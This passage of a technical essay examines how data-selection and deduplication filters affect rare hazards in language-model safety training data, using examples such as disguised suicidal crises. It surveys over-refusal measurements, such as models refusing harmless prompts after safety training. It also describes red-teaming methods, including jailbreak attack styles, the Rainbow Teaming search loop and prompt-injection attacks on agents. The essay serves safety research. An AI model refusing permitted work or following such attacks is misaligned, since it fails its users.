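In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on preference pairs. They combined five safety datasets into a pool of about 259,000 pairs, selected 30,000 pairs in various ways, and trained models on them with DPO. The experiment shows which safety pairs are most useful when a developer can't train on all of them. It can't show whether a filter would remove safety pairs from a general dataset, because the whole pool is about safety.

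DOG-DPO works in four steps:

1. Run both answers through the model that will later be trained, average its internal representation of each answer, and calculate the pair's difference vector (better minus worse).
2. Find the 50 directions along which these vectors vary most in the largest dataset. For each other dataset, add directions for variation that the 50 don't capture.
3. Describe each pair by how far its vector extends along each direction, squared. The length of this list of numbers is the pair's strength, q.
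4. Repeatedly add the pair that most increases a mixture of 90% determinant gain and 10% strength.

As in other determinant-based selection, similar pairs add little. But DOG-DPO multiplies each similarity by the strengths of the two pairs, so for two pairs with similarity s the determinant is:

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

This can reverse the order in which the method chooses pairs. In the earlier example, a plain determinant rule gave the crisis pair a value of 0.84 and the pair about polite emails 0.36. If the crisis pair has a strength of 0.5 and the email pair a strength of 1, the crisis pair's value falls to 0.25 × 0.84, or 0.21, while the email pair's stays at 0.36, so the method chooses the email pair first.

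Disguised cases could easily have low strength. A refusal and instructions for poisoning someone are very different answers, so their difference vector is likely to be long. In the conversation about the dog's microchip, both answers may be calm, helpful and partly about changing the registration, so their difference vector could be shorter. Zhang and colleagues note that they tested the method on data in which the two answers typically differ sharply.

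DOG-DPO also favors typical pairs over anomalous ones. Along the extra directions for each dataset, it multiplies a pair's values by:

weight = e^(−D² / 2)

D is the preference pair's distance from the dataset's average, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. The pair's weight is 0.61 when D is 1, 0.14 when D is 2 and 0.01 when D is 3. Giving unusual pairs less weight is a sensible defense against junk, but a pair about a rare hazard may be unusual too.

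The weight may be too strict even for ordinary pairs. The average of D² equals the number of directions, so with 10 extra directions, a pair with an average D² gets a weight of e^−5, or less than 0.01. The researchers point out that the weight pushes most pairs' values toward zero. If so, the extra directions, meant to preserve each dataset's particular risks, may have little influence on the selection. None of the paper's ablations removes the weight, so its effect on unusual pairs is unknown.

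### Attack success after DOG-DPO

The table shows the average attack success rate over four tests, calculated from the paper's robustness scores. Lower is better.

| Training data | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% | 25.4% |
| Random 30,000 pairs | 30.8% | 18.9% |
| K-means, 30,000 pairs | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| DOG-DPO, 30,000 pairs | 22.8% | 3.4% |
| All 259,000 pairs | 25.6% | 2.3% |

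These are large gains over random selection, and DOG-DPO came close to the full dataset's results on Llama and beat them on Gemma. With only 10,000 pairs, it cut attack success on Llama to 4.4%, compared with 19.1% for random selection. The gains didn't come from a general increase in refusals. On 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, Llama refused 15.7% when trained with DOG-DPO and 16.0% when trained on randomly selected data. For Gemma, the rates were 22.3% and 24.4%.

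The advantage of simple k-means clustering was less consistent. When the researchers trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B with a method that updates only a small part of the model, attack success averaged 5.3% for random selection, 5.7% for k-means and 2.2% for DOG-DPO. The listed settings include only one random seed, so differences of a point or less could be noise.

The experiment also tested two score-based methods. DEITA uses a language model to rate quality and complexity. With it, attacks on the 8B model succeeded 20.2% of the time on average, nearly four times the rate for random selection. On the smaller Llama, it did slightly better than random selection. Selective DPO, which drops the pairs that a model finds hardest, blocked almost every attack in three of the four tests on the 8B model, but the model refused 39% of the harmless prompts in one of them. Both results support the concern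 that quality and difficulty scores can affect safety in ways that general benchmarks don't reveal.

It is less clear which hazards benefited. The largest dataset, CValues, has 130,575 pairs, and the smallest, Safer-Instruct, has 5,721 pairs on hate speech and self-harm. A random sample of 30,000 pairs would include about 660 from Safer-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues state that DOG-DPO selects more evenly across the datasets, but they don't report how many pairs it took from each, so the number of self-harm pairs could have risen or fallen.

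Keeping more of these pairs wouldn't necessarily help a person in crisis. The paper describes the preferred answers in Safer-Instruct as typically "empathetic but firm refusals", which suit a request for self-harm methods better than a veiled goodbye. In one CValues pair the paper prints, a user writes that their thinking has become chaotic and their decisions keep going wrong. The preferred answer declines to advise or support such "negative and dangerous behavior" and urges respect for the law. The rejected answer recommends extreme sports and gambling. A filter that compares difference vectors can't detect that both answers are bad.

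### How much safety data a model needs

If a few thousand pairs are enough to make a model safe, a filter could delete most of a large safety dataset without much harm. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested how much preference data DPO needs. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine sources, removed near-duplicates with MinHash, and rewrote the rest in 20 attack styles meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The resulting dataset, Egida, has 61,830 prompts. For each of four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, they paired the model's own unsafe answers with safe answers from other models.

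Training reduced attack success by 10 to 30 percentage points on topics and attack styles that were absent from the training data. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Developers had already given all four models safety training, so the 2,000 pairs probably strengthened existing behavior more than they taught anything new.

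This is encouraging for general resistance to attacks, but 2,000 pairs is a small set for covering any single rare hazard. A hazard that made up 0.1% of the set would appear in two pairs.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to 12. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data mattered more. The test topics (weapons and illegal substances, non-violent crimes, and health) never appeared in training, so the experiment measures how well a model handles unfamiliar topics. It doesn't show that deleting topics is harmless, because it didn't compare a model trained on health pairs with one whose health pairs had been removed.

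Adding more safety data to make up for a hazard lost in filtering can make some models refuse more harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 20% of harmless prompts after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 50,000 pairs that included data from other sources, refused up to 35% of one set of harmless prompts and 70% of a harder set. Qwen 2.5 72B showed no such increase even with 100,000 pairs.

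### How varied the data should be

In supervised fine-tuning, variety seems to matter more. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, had an uncensored language model play many characters and write harmful requests across 14 kinds of harm. They paired the requests with safe answers and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 3,000 pairs.

One experiment did nearly the opposite of diversity filtering. The researchers compared three training sets of 3,000 examples each: a random sample of their data, the examples that shared the most wording with others, and the same kinds of requests rewritten in simpler vocabulary. Averaged over seven tests, attacks succeeded 27% of the time before training, 12% after training on the random sample, and 19% after training on either of the less varied sets. Because the sets were the same size, this is fairly strong evidence that repetitive wording makes safety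 data less useful.

Training on a variety of attack methods helped too. Average attack success was 24% after training on one method of disguising requests, 20% after training on another, and 10% after training on a mixture of six. One of the tests used a method that only the mixture included. Without that test, the averages are 20%, 17% and 10%, so the mixture still does best, but by a smaller margin.

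It isn't clear why Egida showed so little benefit from variety. Its models had already had safety training, and its tests used only unfamiliar attack styles, while some of the TRIDENT tests used styles that the mixture contained. The difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning may also contribute.

The answers in a dataset can affect safety more than the variety of its prompts. Wu and colleagues also compared existing datasets, using 3,000 examples from each. Training on HH-RLHF left average attack success at 32%, compared with 12% for AART, a set of machine-written red-team prompts, even though HH-RLHF has more varied vocabulary. The researchers wrote careful new answers for AART, which has none, but kept HH-RLHF's original answers. A developer who filtered these datasets by prompt variety might keep the one that protects less against attacks.

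### When a whole kind of hazard is missing

A filter that deletes every example of a hazard will do less damage if the model can apply what it learned from other hazards. Wu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one model on two of their 14 kinds of harm and another on all 14. The model trained on two kinds was somewhat safer on those two and less safe on the other 12. Both were safer than the model before fine-tuning.

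In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, also with supervised fine-tuning. They started from a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful prompts. Every training set had 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered either many hazards or only one (harassment or illegal acts). The researchers removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, and examples of illegal acts that also involved misinformation, then tested the models on the missing subjects and on hazards in general.

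Training on examples of one hazard reduced the rate of harmful answers by about 56 percentage points even in the worst case. But these models were less safe than models trained on broader data, so some of the protection depended on examples of the other hazards.

Transfer also occurs with DPO. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters to resist requests for hate speech, and it became much better at refusing such requests about groups absent from its training data. However, this transfer seems incomplete in ordinary models. When the researchers tested 14 models with similar attacks on 16 minority groups, a single model's rate of safe answers varied by up to 42% between groups.

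These findings suggest that a model would probably keep some defense against requests about a weapon even if it lost all the pairs about that weapon. Harassment, theft and hate speech all call for some form of refusal, so a model can learn to refuse from one and apply it to another. The findings are much less reassuring about a disguised crisis, because those examples would not teach a model to ask about suicide when somebody wants to transfer a dog's registration.

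### Results by hazard category

For common hazards that users state openly, the evidence favors selecting for variety, or at least suggests that it does little harm. DOG-DPO reports large gains over random selection, and TRIDENT found that repetitive sets did worse. But none of these studies reports how a diversity filter affects a hazard that makes up as little as 0.1% of the data.

Egida shows one reason for the gap. Its prompts cover 27 topics, including suicide, but some topics have so few prompts that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend combining them before analysis. They grouped suicide with dangerous activities and used the whole group for training, so their test results by topic don't include suicide.

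Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, also trained models on safety pairs with DPO. Their method, which presents the pairs in order of difficulty, reduced harmful answers on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 points on average. But all their models trained on the same pairs, so the study doesn't show how selecting pairs affects safety.

Their earlier cleaning of the data could matter more for rare hazards than the order. They kept a pair only if a language model classified the preferred answer as safe and the rejected one as unsafe. The model classified 82.2% of the preferred answers from PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, so at most 17.8% of those pairs could remain. At that rate, a hazard with 100 pairs would have no more than 18 left before diversity filtering started.

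When researchers report categories separately, the differences are large. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of models' safety, security and privacy, found an average gap of 16.8 points between a model's best and worst categories on the same safety alignment test. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after safety training with reinforcement learning. The training helped most with harassment, misinformation and general harm. But for chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker with plenty of computing power could get harmful answers more efficiently from the safety-trained version. This shows that a model can become safer on average while becoming easier to exploit in the highest-stakes categories, though filtering wasn't the cause in this case.

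Averaging over repeated attacks can also hide failures, as *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. That paper tests 159 harmful requests. If an attacker tried each one 100 times and succeeded once on each of 30 requests and never on the rest, the average success rate would be 0.19%, but the attacker would have obtained harmful answers to 19% of the requests.

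The averages in DOG-DPO would be just as insensitive to a rare hazard. Suppose two of the 200 prompts in one of its four tests concerned the hazard, and a filter made the model fail on both. Attack success would rise by 1 point on that test and by 0.25 points on the four-test average. DOG-DPO's advantage over random selection on Llama 3.2 3B was 15.4 points, so the average would still show a large improvement.

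More prompts of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem for disguised crises. Attack tests count a refusal as a success, so a model that refused to talk to a suicidal user would pass. The microchip conversation contains no harmful request, so such a test wouldn't normally include it.

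## Red teaming and tests for lost cases

A test can include something like the microchip conversation only if somebody has found or written it. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a developer would have to read about 2,000 ordinary messages to find one, and would still have to recognize it. Requests for dangerous biological help rarely reach feedback data unless red teamers write them. Red teams therefore supply many of the rare cases in both training data and tests, and a diversity filter can remove those cases from either.

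### What human experts add

People can notice problems that nobody has a category for yet. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how red teamers discovered that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to. Searching logs for known hazards would not have found this. Outside experts also bring knowledge of subjects such as medicine, law and regional politics. Anthropic works with external experts to test its models on the topics its usage policy covers.

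OpenAI asks red teamers to record each finding in a fixed format. A record usually contains either the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, along with the category of harm, a risk level, and notes on how the red teamer chose that level. Embeddings lack this information about hazard and severity, so a developer who keeps the records attached to the data can check how a filter affects each category.

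Human red teaming is slow, so developers often have people write a first set of prompts and then have a language model produce more like them. But automated methods often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). To address this, OpenAI rewarded its automated red teamer for attacks that both succeeded and differed from its earlier attempts.

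### Searches that reward variety

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built variety into the search itself. Their method stores prompts in a grid, with ten kinds of risk along one side and ten styles of asking along the other. It repeats five steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and choose a different cell to improve.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's risk and style.
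3. Drop the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Have the target model answer the new prompt, and have a judge compare this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell.
5. Keep whichever prompt led to the more unsafe answer, and delete the other.

After 2,000 rounds against a small Llama 2 model, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts produced unsafe answers. The check in step 3 dropped about 24% of new prompts. Without the check, 99% of stored prompts succeeded, but the overlap in their wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the search reused effective prompts in several cells. The diversity filter therefore helped the search find a wider range of weaknesses.

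However, the grid keeps only one prompt for each combination of risk and style, even if the combination contains several weaknesses. One user might say goodbye through a character in a play and another through a character in a bedtime story. If both conversations count as self-harm and role play, the search keeps only one.

Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) criticize this rule in *RainbowPlus* for discarding prompts that could have led to further discoveries. Their method keeps every prompt that a judge model considers at least moderately likely to have produced an unsafe answer. In tests on one model, it kept an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for the original method. The two methods had similar variety scores, but to save computing time, the score for RainbowPlus came from a version that keeps only the best prompt in each cell. It isn't clear how many of the 10,418 prompts reveal different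 weaknesses and how many reveal the same one in different words.

### Sampling many answers

A model that refuses a dangerous request once may not refuse it every time. If each answer has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each answer has a 1% chance of being unsafe, 64 independent answers have a 47% chance of including at least one unsafe answer. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a way to find such failures with less computation than generating a thousand full answers. The method starts many answers to the same prompt, repeatedly keeps a fluent and varied subset, and finishes only those. Averaged over four models and four test sets, 16 answers chosen this way included an unsafe one for 83% of prompts, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary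 samples. Diversity filtering helps here because most of the answers it drops are near-identical refusals.

Hajra and colleagues then trained a model with reinforcement learning, using the unsafe answers as bad examples and refusals as good ones. This is fairly close to training on preference pairs. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 36% when the unsafe answers came from ordinary sampling, and to 24% when they came from the new method. The researchers attribute the difference to variety in the unsafe answers, which would agree with the TRIDENT results. But their method usually also finds more unsafe answers, so part of the gain may come from having more examples.

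A filter that compares only prompts could undo this gain by keeping a single pair for each request.

Repeated sampling finds rare answers to a known prompt, so it helps little with disguised crises, where the hard part is thinking of a conversation to test. A model might miss the signs of distress in the microchip conversation nearly every time, so one answer would be enough to reveal the failure.

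### From a finding to the training set

The table follows an invented finding, in which a red teamer discovers that a model overlooks veiled goodbyes in practical requests.

| Step | Versions left |
|---|---|
| The red teamer records the microchip conversation | 1 |
| Colleagues and a language model write other versions, about pensions, house keys and so on | 60 |
| A wording check drops versions too close to the original | 45 |
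| Annotators compare two answers to each remaining prompt | 45 |
| Semantic deduplication compares only the prompts | 3 |
| A final selection keeps one pair for each combination of hazard and style | 1 |

Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they reduce 60 versions of the weakness to one. The model may learn to respond well to the question about the dog and still miss the same signs in a question about a pension. The developer's records would show that the finding had reached the training data, so the weakness might look fixed. The annotators' work on the other 44 pairs would also go to waste.

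Laboratories turn red-teaming findings into training data, and the most detailed recent account is OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). It describes GPT‑Red, an automated red teamer that specializes in prompt injections, which are instructions that outsiders hide in web pages, emails or files to take control of an AI agent. OpenAI says human red teaming produces valuable examples, but not in the volume and variety that training needs. It trained GPT‑Red against a range of defending models, so GPT‑Red had to find new attacks as the defenders improved. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6.

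An early version of GPT‑Red discovered a new class of attacks that succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT‑5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT‑5.6. In a separate test against GPT‑5.1, GPT‑Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

This approach would be harder to apply to disguised crises. GPT‑Red can learn from a huge number of attempts because a program can often check whether an agent followed a hidden instruction. Answers to someone in distress are much harder to judge, and even clinicians often disagree about them.

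Findings also become permanent tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes checking that GPT‑6 Astra's safeguards still covered every jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing before starting a new round of red teaming. This helps protect against filtering, because a finding stays in the test even if a filter removes it from the training data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT‑5.6 on difficult requests from real use and human red teaming, including severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, as in the microchip conversation.

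Red-team findings can lead to fixes other than new training data, such as separate classifiers that block dangerous answers. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them after each round and the institute tested them again. OpenAI's posts don't describe any deduplication between discovery and training, so outsiders can't tell how many versions of a finding remain in the training data.

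### Comparing retention by hazard category

The simplest test of a filter requires no model training. The developer labels the pool's examples by hazard, runs the filter, and compares the share of each hazard's examples it keeps with the share kept by a random subset of the same size. Red-team findings are often already labeled, but labeling the rest of the pool usually requires a classifier.

Of the 100,000 preference pairs in the pool, 100 concern one rare hazard. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 true cases and 999 false ones, so only about one in twelve flagged pairs concerns the hazard.

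These false cases can hide a large loss. Suppose a filter keeps 20% of the rare pairs and 50% of everything else:

| Flagged pairs | In the pool | Random half, on average | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 45 | 18 |
| False cases | 999 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| Total | 1,089 | 544.5 | 517.5 |

The total number of flagged pairs is only 5% lower than in a random half. About 95% of random halves would contain between 512 and 577 flagged pairs, so a developer who looked only at the total would have no clear evidence that the filter had deleted 80% of the rare pairs.

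People could solve this by reading the 1,089 flagged pairs, which would take about 36 hours at two minutes each. The developer could then compare the 18 true cases that survived with the 36 to 54 that a random half would normally contain, and the loss would be obvious.

The 10 rare pairs that the classifier missed are much harder to find. They are among 98,911 unflagged pairs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one. The missed pairs are also likely to be the disguised ones, so a filter could keep most of the flagged cases, pass this test, and still delete every disguised case.

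Testing many hazard categories at once makes false alarms more likely. PKU-SafeRLHF uses 19 categories. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 62% chance that at least one will look damaged by luck alone. A developer can divide the 5% by 19 and investigate only categories that meet the stricter cutoff, but this makes real losses in small categories even harder to detect.

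### Planting known cases

Planting test cases avoids the labeling problem because the developer already knows their hazards. The developer writes the cases, adds them to the pool, runs the filter and counts how many remain. Planting several versions of each situation is best, because different versions test for different mistakes.

| Version | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The message about the coin, rephrased | The filter may drop it |
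| A decisive detail | A button battery in place of the coin | The filter keeps both |
| A disguise | A goodbye several messages before a practical question | The filter keeps it |
| A harmless lookalike | A question about which toys contain button batteries | The filter keeps it |

The developer should count both the situations and the versions that survive filtering. Suppose there are 20 situations with five versions each. Selecting a random half of the pool would keep about 50 of the 100 versions and at least one version of about 19 situations. A filter that kept exactly one version of each situation would preserve all 20 situations but only 20 versions, which is slightly better than random selection on situations and much worse on versions. The number of situations matters more if the versions differ only in wording, while the number of versions matters more if they need different answers.

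Planting too many cases at once can distort the result. Adding 100 would double the number of rare-hazard cases in the example pool, and k-means might give the planted cases their own cluster even though the real ones don't have one. A developer could instead plant one situation at a time and run the filter 20 times. This is usually practical because the embeddings of the other 100,000 pairs can be reused.

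If one person writes all five versions of a planted case, they may resemble one another more than messages from five people would, making the filter look harsher than it is. Selecting versions by their similarity to the original creates another problem, because it excludes disguised cases that look quite unlike the original, so the test can't show what happens to them. *RMGAP*, for example, accepts a paraphrase only if its cosine similarity to the original prompt is at least 0.70. That is a sensible way to check that two prompts mean the same thing, but it would exclude such disguises.

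When a planted case disappears, the developer should read the example the filter kept in its place. If the pool already contained a real case with the same hazard and right answer, little may have been lost. But if the kept example is an ordinary question about swallowing a coin, the filter has made the kind of error the test was meant to find.

### Training four models

Counting shows which cases a filter removes, but not whether their removal makes a model less safe. To find out, a developer can train the same starting model on four datasets:

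- The full data
- A random subset
- A filtered subset of the same size
- The filtered subset with the lost rare cases restored

In the example, a filter keeps 20 of the 100 rare pairs. To restore the other 80 without changing the size of the subset, the developer removes 80 ordinary pairs at random, or 0.16% of the 50,000. The table shows three possible patterns, with invented failure rates on the rare hazard.

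| Full data | Random subset | Filtered subset | Rare cases restored | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | Training on less data did the harm |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 1% | The missing rare cases did the harm |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 4% | The filter changed something else that matters |

A developer who finds that the filtered model is less safe needs the last model to tell whether the missing cases were responsible. The filter might also have removed related hazards or changed the kinds of refusals in the data. Most published comparisons can't separate these two explanations.

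The test cases must describe situations that differ from those in the restored pairs. If the developer restores one version of the microchip conversation and tests on another, the model may do well only because the two are similar. Tests should also include harmless requests, since restoring dangerous prompts could make the model refuse too often.

A fixed set of test prompts can still make a model look safer than it is. Samvelyan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 2 on refusals of prompts from 12 of their grids, then tested it on 300 prompts from three others. Attack success fell from 92% to 0.3%. They then ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, and 39% of the prompts it found succeeded. The 300 test prompts came from searches for weaknesses in the old model, while the new search could look for weaknesses that remained. A developer comparing four models should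 therefore use fixed prompts and also run a new search of the same length against each one.

### How many trials are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that a model never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. At 1%, a chatbot would fail 10,000 of every million users in crisis.

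Comparing two models takes many more trials. If their true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so two equally safe models would appear to differ 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the developer would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

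| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials per model |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

The formula is less accurate when it predicts only a few failures, as it does for 1% and 5%. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of trials needed. In the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails on, about 800 prompts are enough to tell 1% from 2%.

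Few developers could get 2,300 natural cases of one rare hazard. At a rate of 0.05%, they would have to search about 4.6 million messages. It is tempting to use fewer prompts and sample many answers to each, but answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If there are m answers per prompt and their results have a correlation of r, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly:

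total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 23 prompts, 100 answers each and a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same prompt, the 2,300 answers give about as much information as 110 independent trials. Sampling more answers makes the estimated failure rate for those 23 prompts more precise but reveals little about other prompts.

Errors in judging make small differences harder to detect. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures, true failure rates of 1% and 2% look like about 2% and 3%, and the number of trials needed rises from 2,300 to about 3,900. Real judges may make more mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues checked 100 prompts and answers and found that GPT‑4 agreed with people about whether an answer was unsafe 81% of the time, while people agreed with one another 83% of the time.

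The calculation also treats each trained model as fixed. Two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, and testing them on more questions doesn't remove that difference. Training three models on each of the four datasets would show a developer much more clearly how much results vary between training runs, but it would require training 12 models in total.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks that may appear only with more prompts than a test contains. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if most of its answers are good. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the magnitude of its logarithm by about the same factor.

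For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The base-10 logarithm of that chance has gone from −3 to −2, so it has been multiplied by two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives −1.33, or about 5%, for the worst of 10,000, and −0.89, or about 13%, for the worst of 100,000.

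When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer about a serious risk, but far too rough to show whether a filter has raised a failure rate from 1% to 2%. The method also assumes that the test set contains the same kinds of prompts that users will send, so a forecast from a test set with no disguised crises doesn't cover them.

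### Deduplicated test sets

Developers deduplicate test sets too, so a test may lack the very cases that a filter removed from the training data. *RMGAP* grouped prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 and kept one from each group. This removed only 5% of the prompts, reducing them from 3,563 to 3,371, but if the only message about a button battery was among those removed, the benchmark couldn't be used to check whether a reward model had learned the difference between a battery and a coin.

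An earlier step removed far more, deleting 1,276 of the original 5,551 prompts because they contained characters outside English text and scientific notation, or phrases that often introduce a role, such as "you are", "you're" and "imagine". The phrase rule would delete a message that began "you're the only one I can tell", as well as many requests for fiction and role play, where newer models still sometimes handle suicide badly.

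*RMGAP* tests whether reward models recognize preferences for different styles. Its safety prompts are all harmless requests that look dangerous, and its developers discarded any whose answers included a standard refusal. These choices suit the benchmark's purpose, but they mean a reward model can do well on the safety part by matching the right style to harmless questions, such as one about the definition of armed robbery. A developer who used that score to check a diversity filter would learn almost nothing about how the filter affected responses to crises or dangerous requests.

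The problem is worst when the training data and the test come from the same pool and go through the same filter. Suppose a pool contains 100 groups of near-duplicates, each with one ordinary prompt and one dangerous prompt. The filter keeps the prompt with the higher quality score in each group, which is the ordinary one in 90 groups. The same 90 dangerous prompts are then missing from both the training data and the test. The 10 that remain in the test are versions of cases the model has trained on, so it may get a perfect score. If the developer instead picked one prompt from each group at random, separately for training and testing, about 50 dangerous prompts would be missing from the training data, and about 25 of those would appear in the test.

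Deduplicating a test is still useful because repeated prompts don't give independent results, so they make the test look larger than it is. A developer can avoid this problem without deleting anything by grouping similar prompts and counting a group as failed if the model fails any prompt in it. For example, if a model gives good advice about a child who has swallowed a coin, a magnet, a grape or a tablet, but not a battery, it scores 80% on the five prompts but fails the group.

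## Selection rules that protect rare cases

A developer who knows that a filter loses rare cases can change the filter, exempt some pairs from it, or repair the dataset afterwards. Each option needs information that a similarity score doesn't contain, so someone usually has to supply it before the filter runs. In the example pool of 100,000 preference pairs, a filter that halves the data keeps 20 of the 100 pairs about one rare hazard, while a random half would contain about 50. The table shows what five safeguards would change.

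| Safeguard | What the developer must know | Rare pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Protected list, exempt from filtering | Which pairs concern the hazard | 100 |
| Minimum of 50 pairs per hazard category | The category of every pair | 50 |
| Higher duplicate threshold for safety data | Which pairs are safety data | 20 to 100, depending on how similar they are |
| Extra training weight for surviving pairs | Which survivors concern the hazard, and its share before filtering | 20, each counted 2.5 times |
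| Diversity measured on safety-related features | A sample of safety data and a sample of ordinary data | At least one for each feature the subset covers |

Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from supervised fine-tuning, including all the results from the real-estate chatbot, STAR-1 and LIS below.

### Protected lists and minimum counts

A protected list is the most reliable safeguard for cases that a developer can identify, and it works well even when the classifier used to build it makes mistakes. A classifier that finds 90 of the 100 rare pairs and wrongly flags 999 others is too inaccurate for counting losses, but its false alarms do little harm on a protected list. If the developer exempts all 1,089 flagged pairs, the only rare pairs the filter can remove are the 10 that the classifier missed. If the filter keeps 20% of those, about 92 rare pairs remain. The false alarms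 take up about 500 more places than they would if half the data were chosen at random, or 1% of the subset. But the 10 missed pairs are probably the disguised ones, so the developer should also add cases that red teamers or clinicians have recorded.

The developer should keep the protected pairs out of the comparison. If they go into the subset first, the filter will drop ordinary pairs that resemble them. For example, if the message about the button battery is protected, the filter would delete the one about the coin, which could make the model over-cautious.

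Minimum counts suit a developer with many hazards to cover. If the filter keeps 20 of a category's 100 pairs and the minimum is 50, the developer restores 30 of the deleted 80 at random. With the 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF, a minimum of 50 per category would take up at most 950 of the 50,000 places. If a category has only 10 pairs, all 10 stay, and the developer knows to collect more. DRoP's quotas are harder to use here because they depend on error rates, which can't be measured well with a few test cases.

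Requiring a minimum number of pairs from a rare category protects the category but not the variety within it. If 90 of the 100 rare pairs state the danger openly and 10 disguise it, selecting 50 at random would keep about 5 disguised pairs, while selecting by quality score might keep none.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues tested whether selecting equal numbers of safety examples from each harm category works better than selecting them at random (*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus a small number of safety examples from a pool of 2,483, which a language model had labeled by kind of harm. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after fine-tuning.

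| Safety examples added | Random | Equal numbers per category | Most typical of each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 48.1% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 23.9% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 11.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 8.7% |

Selecting equal numbers of examples from each category helped most when the total was 150, and even then the margins of error overlapped slightly. With 350 or more examples, picking those closest to the center of each category did worse than random selection. This agrees with DRoP's results on images, where random selection within classes also worked well. The averages don't show whether the rarest categories gained the most.

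Pham and colleagues got better results by using only refusals of harmful requests, which reduced attack success to 20.4% with 150 examples. That rule would be a poor choice for crises because it would exclude the microchip conversation, which contains no harmful request and to which a refusal wouldn't be a good answer.

A developer can also choose which deleted pairs to restore by testing the model on them. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that safety examples a model still fails on protect it better than ones it already handles, even when every example has the same refusal as its answer. The method places the model's own answer and the reference answer on a scale from complying to refusing, and picks the examples with the largest gaps between the two. When 1% of safety data was added to other fine-tuning data, the average attack success rate on a Llama 3 model was 13.7%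 with this method, compared with 59.2% with random selection.

In the example pool, the developer could run the model on the 80 deleted prompts and restore the 30 it handles worst. People would have to judge the answers to crisis prompts, because a scale from complying to refusing doesn't measure whether the model asks the user about suicide.

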